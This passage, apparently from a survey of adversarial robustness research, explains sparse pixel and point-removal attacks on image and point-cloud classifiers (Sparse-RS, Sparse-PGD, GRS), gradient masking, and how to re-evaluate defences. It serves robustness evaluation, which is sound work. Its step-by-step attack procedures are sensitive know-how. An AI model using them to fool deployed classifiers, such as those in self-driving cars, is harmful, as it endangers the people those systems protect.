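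If a person cannot recognise the remaining points, the classifier's error is not evidence that it is flawed. At large budgets, no classifier could avoid such errors. Suppose that removing $k$ points from a cup and $k$ points from a vase can leave the same cloud. A classifier gives that cloud one label, which is wrong for at least one of the two objects, so it cannot be robust on both at budget $k$. Real samples rarely match exactly, but near matches cause almost the same difficulty. This effect may be a large part of the reason PointNet scores 0% after 75% of the points are removed.

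The objection is weaker at small budgets, since removing 32 of 2,048 points does not make a person in a coat look like a plant. A rough calculation shows how much it could explain in the middle range. With 200 points removed, PointNet scored 43.4 percentage points lower under the saliency search than under random removal. If people also misread half of the clouds behind this difference, and the search found no other way to fool the network on those objects, accuracy would be about 66%, still almost 22 points below the random result. The true share could be smaller or larger than half, because Zheng and colleagues give examples but no count. Asking people to identify the damaged clouds would measure it.

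How much the objection matters also depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a network recognises shapes as well as people do, an evaluator should leave out the clouds that people misread. For a self-driving car, the correct label is that of the object on the road. A pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian when the remaining points no longer look like one, because a wrong label is just as dangerous even if a person would have made the same mistake.

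## Searches for the most damaging pixels to change

An attacker with a budget of $k$ can change up to $k$ pixels of an image to any colour. There are about $5.5 \times 10^{41}$ ways to pick 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Even if each picked pixel may take only the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each fully off or fully on, there are about $6 \times 10^{59}$ possible changed images.

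Most strong attacks use only the eight colours that have each of the red, green and blue channels at its minimum or maximum. If the classifier's scores were a linear function of the colour values, each channel would do the most damage at one end of its range, so one of these eight colours would always be the best choice. Real networks are only roughly linear, but trying only these colours still works well.

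### Why ordinary gradient attacks fail

Gradient attacks were designed to make small changes to every pixel. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget allows each colour value to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient predicts the effect of such small changes well, but a pixel attack can change a value by up to 1.

The *margin* is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, so a negative margin means an error. Suppose that brightening one pixel by $v$ changes the margin from 1 to $1 - 2v + 3v^2$. The gradient at $v = 0$ is −2, so for $v = 0.03$ it predicts a fall of 0.06, close to the true fall of 0.057. For $v = 1$ it predicts a margin of −1, which would be an error, but the true margin is 2, and no amount of brightening this pixel causes an error.

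*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) turns this into a bound. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, $v$ the change in its colour and $\Delta m$ the true change in margin, then

$$\left|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle\right| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

where $C$ is the number of colour channels and $\lambda_i$ measures how fast the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. In the example, $C = 1$ and $\lambda_i = 6$, so the bound is 3, which is exactly the size of the mistake at $v = 1$. For changes of 8/255 per channel, the same argument gives a bound about a thousand times smaller.

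The paper also measured how well the predicted effect of changing one more pixel correlates with the true effect partway through an attack. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist small changes to all pixels, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks.

The limit on the number of changed pixels also makes the search harder because the allowed images do not form a convex set. If the limit is 20 and two images differ from the original in separate sets of 20 pixels, the image halfway between them differs in 40 and exceeds the limit. A gradient step alters every pixel, so the attack must then undo the changes to all but $k$ pixels, which discards most of the step.

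### Early attacks

The saliency attack JSMA (2016) uses gradients to rank the pixels and changes the top ones step by step. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel ($k = 1$). Their search uses only the network's outputs. It keeps a population of candidates, each a pixel position and a new colour, and repeatedly combines them into new ones. They report that changing one pixel was enough to move 68.36% of the test images in Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10, and 16.04% of ImageNet test images, to at least one other label.

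The success rate on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the test set. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists rates of 63.5% to 71.7% for three networks on the Kaggle images, but 22.6% to 35.2% on the original CIFAR-10 images. The definition of success also matters. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counts only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack, so existing errors cannot raise the rate.

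*SparseFool* (2018) treats the decision boundary as locally flat and looks for a change of small total size, which usually touches few pixels. CornerSearch, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), uses only the classifier's outputs. It tries all eight extreme colours on each pixel in turn and ranks the results. Then it tests combinations of these changes, starting with one pixel and working up to a set maximum. The first pass takes 8,192 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for an ImageNet image.

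In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) ran these older attacks against eight CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist small changes to all pixels. At $k = 20$, the networks' accuracies were 49% to 64% under SparseFool, 27% to 44% under CornerSearch, and 5% to 14% under a newer combination of attacks. SparseFool is at a disadvantage here because it was not designed for a fixed number of pixels, but relying on it would still have meant overestimating each network's worst-case accuracy by at least 43 percentage points.

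### Random search: Sparse-RS

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, do without gradients altogether:

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of the changed pixels to their original colours, and give random extreme colours to the same number of other pixels.
3. Run the classifier. Keep the new version if the margin has fallen, and otherwise return to the previous one.
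4. Repeat from step 2 until the label is wrong or the search reaches its limit, usually 10,000 runs of the classifier.

The search swaps fewer pixels at once as it runs. In the ImageNet tests at $k = 50$, it began by swapping seven or eight pixels at once and ended by swapping one.

At $k = 50$, or 0.1% of the pixels, the random search left two standard ImageNet networks with 1.8% (VGG) and 4.2% (ResNet-50) of their answers correct. The best gradient-based attack on whole pixels in the same comparison left 13.0% and 18.8% correct. At $k = 150$, the random search caused both networks to misclassify every image they had originally classified correctly. For half of these images, it needed at most 25 runs of VGG and 49 runs of ResNet-50.

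Targeted attacks, which aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, were much harder. With 150 pixels, the search succeeded on 98.2% of images for VGG and 95.6% for ResNet-50, but the median number of runs rose to 4,914 for VGG and 6,960 for ResNet-50.

Some papers count colour values instead of pixels. *AutoAdversary* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022), for example, calls each of the three channels at a position a "pixel". This choice makes a large difference to the measured accuracy. Croce and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against changes with a limited $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the colour values. The network's accuracy was 19.0% when the search could change 24 whole pixels and 61.7% when it could change 24 single colour values.

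### An additive model of the search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simple model to show why random proposals can work so well. In the model, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker. Changing any of them lowers the margin by the same amount, changing any other pixel has no effect, and the effects add up. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of them to be helpful.

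Write $N$ = 1,024 for the number of pixels, $k$ = 20 for the budget and $\gamma$ = 50 for the number of helpful pixels. If the current set contains $j$ helpful pixels, swapping one pixel at random improves it only if the swap drops an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one. The probability of this is

$$p_j = \frac{k-j}{k}\cdot\frac{\gamma-j}{N-k}$$

which is about 1 in 20 at $j = 0$ and 1 in 45 at $j = 9$. The search keeps every improvement, so the expected waiting times add up:

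$$\sum_{j=0}^{9}\frac{1}{p_j} = 20.1 + 21.6 + \dots + 44.5 \approx 300$$

The paper shows that a tester who draws 20 new pixels each time, keeping nothing from earlier draws, has a chance of success of at most $\binom{20}{10}(50/1024)^{10}$, or about one in 70 million, per draw. The exact hypergeometric probability is lower, about one in 250 million. Average-case accuracy on such images would be almost 100%, but a gradient-free search would cause each one to be misclassified in about 300 steps.

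In the model, every new pixel gets its best colour. If only one of the eight extreme colours helps and the search picks colours at random, each improvement takes about eight times as long to find. The search then takes about 2,400 steps in total, well within the usual limit of 10,000.

A more important assumption is that partial progress changes the margin. The theory section described a cloud that the classifier misclassified only when five particular points were all missing. If removing four of them left the margin unchanged, a search that relies on improvements in the margin would have no information to guide it. The additive model therefore explains why these searches succeed when they do, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed on every network.

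### Sparse-PGD and the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble

Sparse-PGD is Zhong and Liu's way of making gradients usable for this problem. It writes the change to an image as a product,

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

where $p$ holds a colour change for every pixel, $m$ is a mask with a 1 at each of the $k$ pixels in use and a 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. Each step updates both parts:

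- **The colours.** Each colour value moves by a fixed step in the direction that should raise the loss, within the allowed range.
- **The mask.** Gradients cannot adjust zeros and ones directly, so the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel, adjusts the scores by gradient, and puts the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in the mask.
- **Restarts.** If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row, the attack replaces the scores with new random ones.

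The mask limits the gradient to the colours of the $k$ pixels in use, so the colours of the other pixels don't change. A second version of the attack computes this gradient with smoothed scores instead of the mask, so that every pixel's colour keeps improving. The first version is better at refining a good set of pixels and the second is better at exploring new ones, but neither is stronger on every network.

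Zhong and Liu therefore combine both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called *sparse-AutoAttack*. Each attack gets up to 10,000 steps, and an image counts as broken as soon as one of them succeeds. If calculating a gradient takes as much computation as two runs of the classifier, testing an image that survives all three attacks takes the equivalent of 70,000 runs. Sparse-RS's random search is essential because Sparse-PGD alone greatly overstates the robustness of networks trained against it.

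### Gradient-guided Random Search

Sparse-RS ignores the gradient even when it is informative, while Sparse-PGD follows it even when it is wrong. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack proposed in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, uses the gradient only to suggest changes:

1. Start with $k$ random pixels in random colours, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. For every unchanged pixel, use the sign of the gradient to choose an extreme colour, and estimate how much this change would help. For every changed pixel, estimate how much it currently contributes.
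3. Draw some pixels to add, with a preference for those that should help most, and the same number to drop, with a preference for those that contribute least. Leave out pixels already tried since the last accepted change.
4. Run the classifier on the new version. Keep it only if the margin has really fallen, then return to step 2.

Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and the margin's gradient with respect to those values is −2, 1 and 0.5. Raising red lowers the margin, so the new colour has red at 1. Lowering green and blue also lowers the margin, so both go to 0. The predicted fall in the margin is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.45.

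The strength of the preferences in step 3 depends on a *temperature* $T$. If a pixel's estimate is $z$ standard deviations above the average, the search draws it with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$. When the search adds pixels, $T$ is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. When it removes pixels from the set, $T$ is 1, and the factor is 7.4.

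The difference arises because the estimates are more accurate for changed pixels than for unchanged ones. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist small changes, the estimated contributions of changed pixels had a rank correlation of about 0.64 with their true contributions, while the correlation for the predicted gains of unchanged pixels was at most 0.12. On two of these networks, changing the 0.1% of pixels with the highest predicted gains would on average have raised the margin instead of lowering it.

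Step 4 matters most. When the search accepted every proposed change, as Sparse-PGD does, a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at $k = 5$ rose from 6.0% to 17.5%. For a network trained against sparse changes, accuracy at $k = 20$ rose from 58.0% to 87.2%. Choosing the extreme colours at random had a much smaller effect, at most 2.5 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 tests.

GRS uses the equivalent of up to 30,000 runs of the classifier per surviving image, less than half the ensemble's maximum. In 17 of 18 main comparisons, accuracy under GRS was lower than under the ensemble or within one percentage point of it. A paired statistical test found GRS significantly stronger in eight of these. In the remaining comparison, accuracy was 6.4% under GRS and 4.7% under the ensemble. GRS needs gradients, so it cannot replace Sparse-RS when an attacker sees only the classifier's outputs.

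### Current results

The table gives attacked accuracy in percent. In the last column, an image counts as broken if either GRS or the ensemble breaks it, so that column gives the tightest upper bound of the three.

| Network | Dataset | $k$ | Ensemble | GRS | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Standard ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
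| Nine networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ changes | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 4.7–13.7 | 3.1–11.8 | 2.6–11.1 |
| ResNet-18, sparse training (sAT) | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 |
| ResNet-18, sparse training (sTRADES) | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 56.3 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20 | 17.6 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 50 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
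| XCiT-S12, trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes | ImageNet | 100 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 11.7 |

The accuracy of standard networks falls to almost zero when the search is allowed to change ten pixels of a CIFAR-10 image or a hundred pixels (0.2%) of an ImageNet image.

Training against small changes to all pixels gives partial protection, which the table doesn't show because its results for those networks use a larger budget. At $k = 10$, where the standard CIFAR-10 network keeps 0.1%, two of the nine keep about 23% and 31%. Networks trained against $\ell_1$ changes do better, probably because $\ell_1$ attacks also tend to concentrate on few pixels. Zhong and Liu found that two of these networks kept about 17% at $k = 20$.

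The two sparse-trained networks, sAT and sTRADES, learned from images attacked with Sparse-PGD. Their scores are by far the highest but also the least certain. A longer run of an earlier version of GRS lowered the sTRADES score from 58.0% to 55.3%.

### Small patches lower the bound further

Zhong and Liu also tested attacks that may change only small square patches. Two patches of 3×3 pixels cover at most 18 pixels, so $k = 20$ allows every such change.

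Yet the patch attacks reduced the sTRADES network's accuracy to 46.7%. The identical architecture and 89.8% accuracy on unmodified images indicate that this is the same network whose accuracy the ensemble, which could change any 20 pixels, reduced to 61.7%. Its worst-case accuracy at $k = 20$ is therefore at most about 47%, not 58%.

The discrepancy is even larger on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. An sAT network trained on these images had an accuracy of 86.2% on intact images and 61.2% when the ensemble could change any 200 pixels. Two patches of 10×10 pixels, which also cover at most 200 pixels, reduced its accuracy to 10.0%. Both accuracies under attack were measured on only 500 images, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of 51 percentage points.

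The searches that could choose any pixels must have missed damaging changes on many images. One likely reason is that the pixels in a patch do most of their damage in combination. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels from the first layer on, so a solid block can form a strong pattern that a few scattered pixels do not. A search that swaps one or two pixels at a time may therefore find no improvement from the individual swaps that would build a damaging block.

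The additive model breaks down for blocks of pixels. In the measurements behind GRS, effects are nearly additive mid-attack, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00, but those measurements compare the effects of adding one pixel and dropping another separately with the effect of doing both at once, and do not test a block of nine pixels. Until someone develops a search that handles blocks and scattered pixels together, an evaluator can run both kinds of attack and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

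### Random pixels at the same budget

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not report the accuracy of the networks in the table when the same number of pixels is changed at random. *SparseFool* compares its attack with random pixel changes and describes the random error rates as "far from comparable" with the attack's, but both the attack and the networks it tests are older.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) tested random damage on a much larger scale by swapping colour values between random positions in CIFAR-10 images, separately for each channel. With 26% of the values swapped, or about 800 per image, three networks kept 63.1%, 31.7% and 15.4% accuracy. Changing 20 pixels alters at most 60 values. Enough random changes can clearly do great harm, but these results do not show the effect of changing 20 random pixels.

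The missing baseline would require no extra computation, because Sparse-RS and GRS both begin with a random change of $k$ pixels. The share of images still classified correctly before the first swap estimates average-case accuracy, with a standard error of at most 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 images. Anyone reporting this figure would need to state the distribution of colours, because Sparse-RS starts from extreme colours and GRS from colours anywhere in the range.

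The gap between worst-case and average-case robustness may be narrower for some image attacks than for point removal. On ImageNet, with $k = 150$ pixels, Sparse-RS made VGG misclassify half of the images within 25 runs of the network, which allows only a few improvements to the initial random change. Many of those images were probably already close to being misclassified after that first change.

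### What "removing" a pixel can mean

All the attacks above can change pixels to any colour. To remove pixels the way points are removed from a point cloud, an evaluator must instead set a fixed rule for what replaces them, and this rule can determine which pixels appear to matter.

Suppose pixel A has brightness 0.9 and lies in an area of the same brightness. Pixel B has brightness 0.1 and is a dark dot in an equally bright area, like an eye in a pale face. The correct label's score rises by 1 for each unit of brightness added to A, and falls by 1 for each unit added to B. Replacing one pixel changes the score as follows:

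| Replacement | Change at A | Change at B |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Grey (0.5) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Average of the neighbours (0.9) | 0 | −0.8 |
| Most damaging brightness | −0.9 | −0.9 |

If removed pixels are replaced with black, removing A does the most damage and removing B helps the classifier. If they are replaced with the average of their neighbours, removing A has no effect and removing B does the damage. If they are replaced with grey, A and B are equally important.

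Each rule for replacing a pixel has side effects. Black changes nothing in areas that are already black and leaves a conspicuous dot in bright ones. The average colour of the training images comes closer to "no information", because many networks subtract it from the input, so a pixel of that colour enters the network as zero. However, a grey dot on a white wall still has a visible edge. Blurring replaces a pixel with a mixture of its surroundings, which almost restores an isolated pixel in a smooth area. A generative model that fills in the gap can restore more, but it can also invent details, and the test then measures the classifier and the generative model together.

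Vision transformers allow something closer to real deletion. They divide an image into patches, label each patch with its position, and process the patches as a set, so an evaluator can leave some out without putting anything in their place. If the evaluator blanked a patch instead, the network would still process it. However, the evaluator can only remove whole patches, typically 256 pixels each in a 16×16 square, so the test cannot represent a budget of 20 pixels. A network trained only on complete sets may also do badly simply because incomplete ones are unfamiliar.

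Worst-case accuracy when a rule fixes the replacement colour is at least as high as when the colours can be chosen freely, and it may be much higher. The standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy of 0.1% at $k = 10$ therefore does not show that removing ten pixels would be nearly as damaging as recolouring them freely.

An evaluator can fix the replacement value and let the search choose only which pixels to change. Croce and colleagues did the equivalent when they used Sparse-RS to attack a detector of malicious Android apps. The detector's input is a list of features that an app either has or lacks, and the attack could only add features, so it had no values to choose. Sparse-RS worked without any other change, and it would work the same way with pixels that can only turn black or grey.

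## Re-evaluations with stronger attacks

A re-evaluation tests a published classifier again at the same budget but with a better search. The classifier's worst-case accuracy stays the same, and only the upper bound on it falls. In the previous section, for example, better searches lowered the upper bound for the sTRADES network at $k = 20$ from 61.3% to about 47%.

The best-known re-evaluations test image classifiers against small changes to all pixels. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly.

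After that, more researchers tested their own defences with *adaptive attacks*, meaning attacks designed for one particular defence, but these tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks. In the same year, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published networks. In all but one case, accuracy was lower than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

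Researchers who set out to break defences tend to pick suspicious ones, so the first two studies do not show how often published figures are wrong. The AutoAttack evaluation covered a much broader sample, and its results suggest that the figures creators reported for their defences were usually too high.

### DUP-Net: from 87.6% to 0%

*DUP-Net* (2018) protects PointNet by cleaning each cloud before classification. It removes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours, then uses a second network to add new points. This raised PointNet's accuracy to 87.6% against attacks that added clusters of points and to 68.4% against attacks that added small objects. Removing points at random gave higher accuracy, at 92.0% and 92.4% respectively.

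The paper also argued that DUP-Net is hard to attack directly because it is not differentiable. Its filter either keeps or removes each point, so the selection has no useful gradient. But an attacker can find which points survive the filter, hold that selection fixed for one attack step, and calculate the gradient through the surviving points.

*On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) attacked DUP-Net's cleaning steps and classifier together, which reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. The paper concludes that defences which transform the input cannot offer true robustness, but the evidence doesn't support this, because breaking one such defence does not show that all of them can be broken.

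The before and after figures also use different attack budgets. The 87.6% is for added clusters, while the 0.0% is for an attack that moves points and tries to keep the total movement small, with no fixed limit. The 0.0% result shows that DUP-Net does not stop an attacker who knows about it, but does not measure DUP-Net's accuracy against a fixed number of added points.

Outlier filters are still in use. Alonso and colleagues placed one in front of PointNet, which raised accuracy on point clouds with 100 added points from 11.6% to 81.3%. None of the attacks they list targets the filter and the network together. DUP-Net's history is a good reason to expect that such an attack would cause many more errors.

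### Gradient masking in a pixel defence

A defence that rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classification is a simple example of gradient masking. A tiny change to a colour usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a gradient search does not move. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and a search that tries changes of 0.1 or more can find them.

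The sAT network from the previous section, which trained on images attacked with Sparse-PGD, has a less obvious form of masking. Its gradients are not zero, but they point the search towards the wrong pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran seven attacks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 20 pixels. The last column of the table shows the opposite pattern on XCiT, an ImageNet network that trained against small changes to all pixels, at a budget of 50:

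| Search | Use of the gradient | Accuracy left, sAT | Accuracy left, XCiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, first version | follows it | 75.4% | 30.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, second version | follows it | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| σ-zero | follows it | 78.4% | 37.2% |
| PGD₀ | follows it | 75.7% | 55.1% |
| GreedyPixel | fixes the order of pixels by it | 73.5% | 58.6% |
| Sparse-RS | none | 35.2% | 40.3% |
| GRS | uses it only for suggestions | 34.8% | 26.4% |
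| Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and GRS combined | mixed | 31.9% | 23.4% |

With 20 pixels changed, sAT classifies about three quarters of the images correctly under Sparse-PGD, but fewer than half as many under random search, which uses no gradients. σ-zero, PGD₀ and GreedyPixel also give figures between 73% and 79%. Their agreement with Sparse-PGD is not independent evidence of robustness, because the gradient attacks share a weakness.

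Measurements partway through a search show that the gradient was unreliable for choosing both pixels and colours. On sAT, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel was −0.29, so the pixels that looked most promising tended to be worse choices than the others. On sAT and sTRADES, a search that only keeps improvements accepted colours chosen using the gradient 10% to 16% less often than random extreme colours.

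Training probably caused this. A network can do well on images attacked with Sparse-PGD by resisting sparse changes, or by having gradients that steer Sparse-PGD away from changes that would fool the network. The sAT network seems to do both. Its 31.9% is far above the 3% to 11% of the nine networks trained against other kinds of change, but 43 points below its figure under Sparse-PGD.

The gradient is useful on XCiT, where Sparse-RS alone would overstate accuracy by at least 17 points. An evaluator does not know in advance whether the gradient will be useful, so Zhong and Liu's ensemble combines Sparse-PGD with a black-box search.

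### Combining several attacks

After running several attacks, an evaluator has to combine the results. Suppose that, out of ten inputs, attack A breaks inputs 1 to 4 and attack B breaks inputs 5 to 8. Each attack leaves an accuracy of 60%, so the mean is also 60%. But an attacker can try both attacks on every input, which leaves only inputs 9 and 10 correctly classified, so the *per-input minimum* is 20%.

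Write $s_{ij} = 1$ if input $i$ survives attack $j$, and 0 if it does not. With $N$ inputs and $J$ attacks, the two figures are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{per-input minimum} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} s_{ij}$$

When all attacks stay within the same threat model, the per-input minimum and the mean over attacks are both upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and the minimum is always at least as tight. Adding an attack never raises the minimum but can raise the mean. In the example, a third attack that fails on every input would raise the mean from 60% to 73% and leave the per-input minimum at 20%.

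The individual accuracies are not enough to calculate the per-input minimum, so the evaluator has to record which inputs each attack broke. If A and B had broken the same four inputs, the combined accuracy would be 60%. On the sAT network, accuracy was 35.2% under the standard ensemble and 34.8% under GRS. But GRS broke 66 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 58 that GRS missed, so the combined accuracy was 31.9%.

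Image researchers who use AutoAttack or its sparse version report the per-input minimum. Practice for point clouds is less strict. Alonso and colleagues, in a paper from May 2026, summarise each network by its mean accuracy over eight attacks. The table shows the networks without any defence on ModelNet40, together with the lowest result from a single attack:

| Network | Mean over eight attacks | Lowest single attack | Type of attack |
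|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.9% | 2.4% | shifts points, using other networks' gradients |
| PointNet++ | 42.6% | 9.3% | shifts points, using other networks' gradients |
| DGCNN | 45.6% | 7.5% | shifts points |
| CurveNet | 66.2% | 0.4% | adds 100 points |
| PointMLP | 42.9% | 6.3% | adds 100 points |

CurveNet ranks first by mean accuracy across the eight attacks but last by accuracy under the single most effective attack. That lowest accuracy is 0.4%, or about ten of the 2,468 test objects. If an object counts as correct only when CurveNet classifies it correctly under all eight attacks, accuracy is at most 0.4% and may be zero.

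The eight attacks remove, add or shift points, so their minimum applies to an attacker who may choose any of these edits. For an evaluator who cares only about removal, the relevant result is that of the removal attack alone, which left CurveNet at 89.3% accuracy. The mean measures how often the network is right when someone picks one of the eight attacks at random, but few attackers would ignore the input and the network when choosing.

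A defence can look better when judged by its lowest result across attacks instead of its mean. Alonso and colleagues' own training method raised the mean by 20 points, but it raised the lowest result by 36 points on average over the five networks, from 5.2% to 41.5%. Stronger attacks might reduce this gain.

### Minimum-norm ensembles

A *minimum-norm attack* looks for the smallest change to each input that causes a misclassification, instead of testing one budget at a time. For example, attack A might find changes of sizes 3 and 9 for two images, and attack B changes of sizes 7 and 4. At a budget of 5, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone. Keeping the smaller size for each image gives 3 and 4, so the combined accuracy is 0%.

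*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a whole pool of attacks. The smallest change that any attack finds for an image is an upper bound on the true minimal change, and together these bounds give an upper bound on the worst-case curve at every budget. Running every attack at full length takes too much computation, so a greedy procedure allocates a fixed number of *queries* (forward or backward passes through the network) where they lower the curve most. Scionis and colleagues chose the allocation on 17 defended networks and tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network.

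With 12,000 queries per image, their ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack in 28 of 39 comparisons at the usual budgets. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, AutoAttack remained stronger by 0.2 points. This small difference suggests that AutoAttack results have held up fairly well for $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the setting researchers have studied most.

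The full curves also show how much a ranking depends on the budget, the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation. Under AutoAttack, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. Even a correct re-evaluation at one budget can therefore provide little evidence about which network is better at another.

For $\ell_0$ budgets, the paper scores its ensemble by how close it comes to the best result from the entire pool of attacks. The ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the 13 test networks. Its gap to the true worst case could be larger than 2%, because the $\ell_0$ pool contains only three attacks, all of which use gradients, and σ-zero gets most of the queries.

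Two of the 30 networks are apparently sAT and sTRADES, on which σ-zero did far worse than random search in the pixel tests above. The ensemble scored about 98% on both. The two papers' numbers are not directly comparable, because Scionis and colleagues appear to count single colour values, not whole pixels. But if misleading gradients weaken every attack in the pool, the results cannot reveal it, because the pool includes no gradient-free search. The pool's results rank sTRADES as the most robust of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks under $\ell_0$, and that ranking needs to be checked with random search. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and note that others can add black-box attacks to the pool.

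### Auto-ART's drops of 12.3 and 23.5 points

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a large gap between average and worst-case accuracy for ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. All ten were trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Their mean accuracy over several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than their $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, and their accuracy under the most damaging norm was 23.5 points lower.

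Each norm allows a different set of changes, so these drops do not measure the effect of a better search. They also depend on the size of change allowed under each norm, since a large enough limit can make any norm the most damaging. The paper lists four or five sizes for each norm without stating which ones the averages include.

It also uses the figure 23.5 inconsistently. In the abstract, 23.5 is the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 is the drop from $\ell_\infty$ accuracy to the worst norm. The figure also appears as the drop for one network.

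A more basic problem is that the paper's detector for gradient masking flags average gradient lengths *above* 0.1, so it would miss the rounding defence described earlier, whose gradients are zero. The reported detection rate of 92% comes from the same 12 examples Talluri used to set the threshold.

Tests by Scionis and colleagues better support the general claim that accuracy under one norm does little to predict accuracy under another. A CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes kept 66.7% accuracy at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget but only 7.8% at the usual $\ell_1$ budget. Another network, apparently sTRADES, ranked first for $\ell_0$ changes but had 0.0% accuracy at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget.

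### Signs of a weak search

Some results reveal that a search has missed damaging changes, even before anyone builds a better one.

| Sign | Why it points to a weak search |
|---|---|
| Random changes do more damage | The search could have tried the same changes. |
| A black-box search beats a white-box one | An attacker who can read the weights can also ignore them. |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the whole input with one from another class. |
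| More steps still lower accuracy | The search had not finished when the evaluator stopped it. |

The comparison with random changes is the most conclusive. If accuracy under attack is higher than average-case accuracy over the same set of changes, the attack has certainly missed errors. Accuracy under attack also should not exceed accuracy on intact inputs, but it did in one of the point-removal tests described earlier.

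Sparse-RS beats Sparse-PGD on seven of twelve CIFAR-10 networks, mostly by a few points, because gradients poorly predict the effect of large changes to single pixels. A small advantage for a black-box search therefore does not prove gradient masking, but the 40-point gap on sAT is a much stronger sign of it.

The results of Alonso and colleagues call for similar caution. One of their attacks uses gradients averaged over several substitute networks instead of the tested network's own gradients. On all five networks trained with the new method, this attack reduced accuracy more than a direct $\ell_\infty$ attack with 20 gradient steps. PointNet++, for example, had an accuracy of 47.5% under the substitute-based attack and 61.8% under the direct one. Either the direct attack was too weak, or the two attacks were not comparable, for example because the substitutes included the tested network.

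The unlimited-budget test works when the attacker can set pixels to any colour or move points anywhere. It is less reliable when the attacker can only delete points, because deletion cannot turn a plant into a chair. If a classifier labels every sparse cloud "plant", it may classify some plants correctly whichever points are removed, and accuracy above zero is then genuine. The same can happen when the attacker can only turn pixels black.

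To check whether more steps would help, the evaluator can plot accuracy against the number of steps, counting an input as broken from its first error onwards. On the network that is apparently sAT, the ensemble of Scionis and colleagues reached 91.1% of the pool's best result with 4,000 queries and 98.2% with 12,000. The score at 4,000 queries was the lowest for any of the 30 networks, so a short test would have overstated this network's robustness the most. A flat curve is weaker evidence, because the search may have found everything or may be stuck, as a gradient search on the rounding defence would be from the first step.

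### Can a finite set of attacks settle worst-case accuracy?

If attacks make a classifier misclassify every input, its worst-case accuracy is exactly 0%. At very small budgets, such as the removal of a single point, an evaluator can also determine worst-case accuracy by testing every allowed change.

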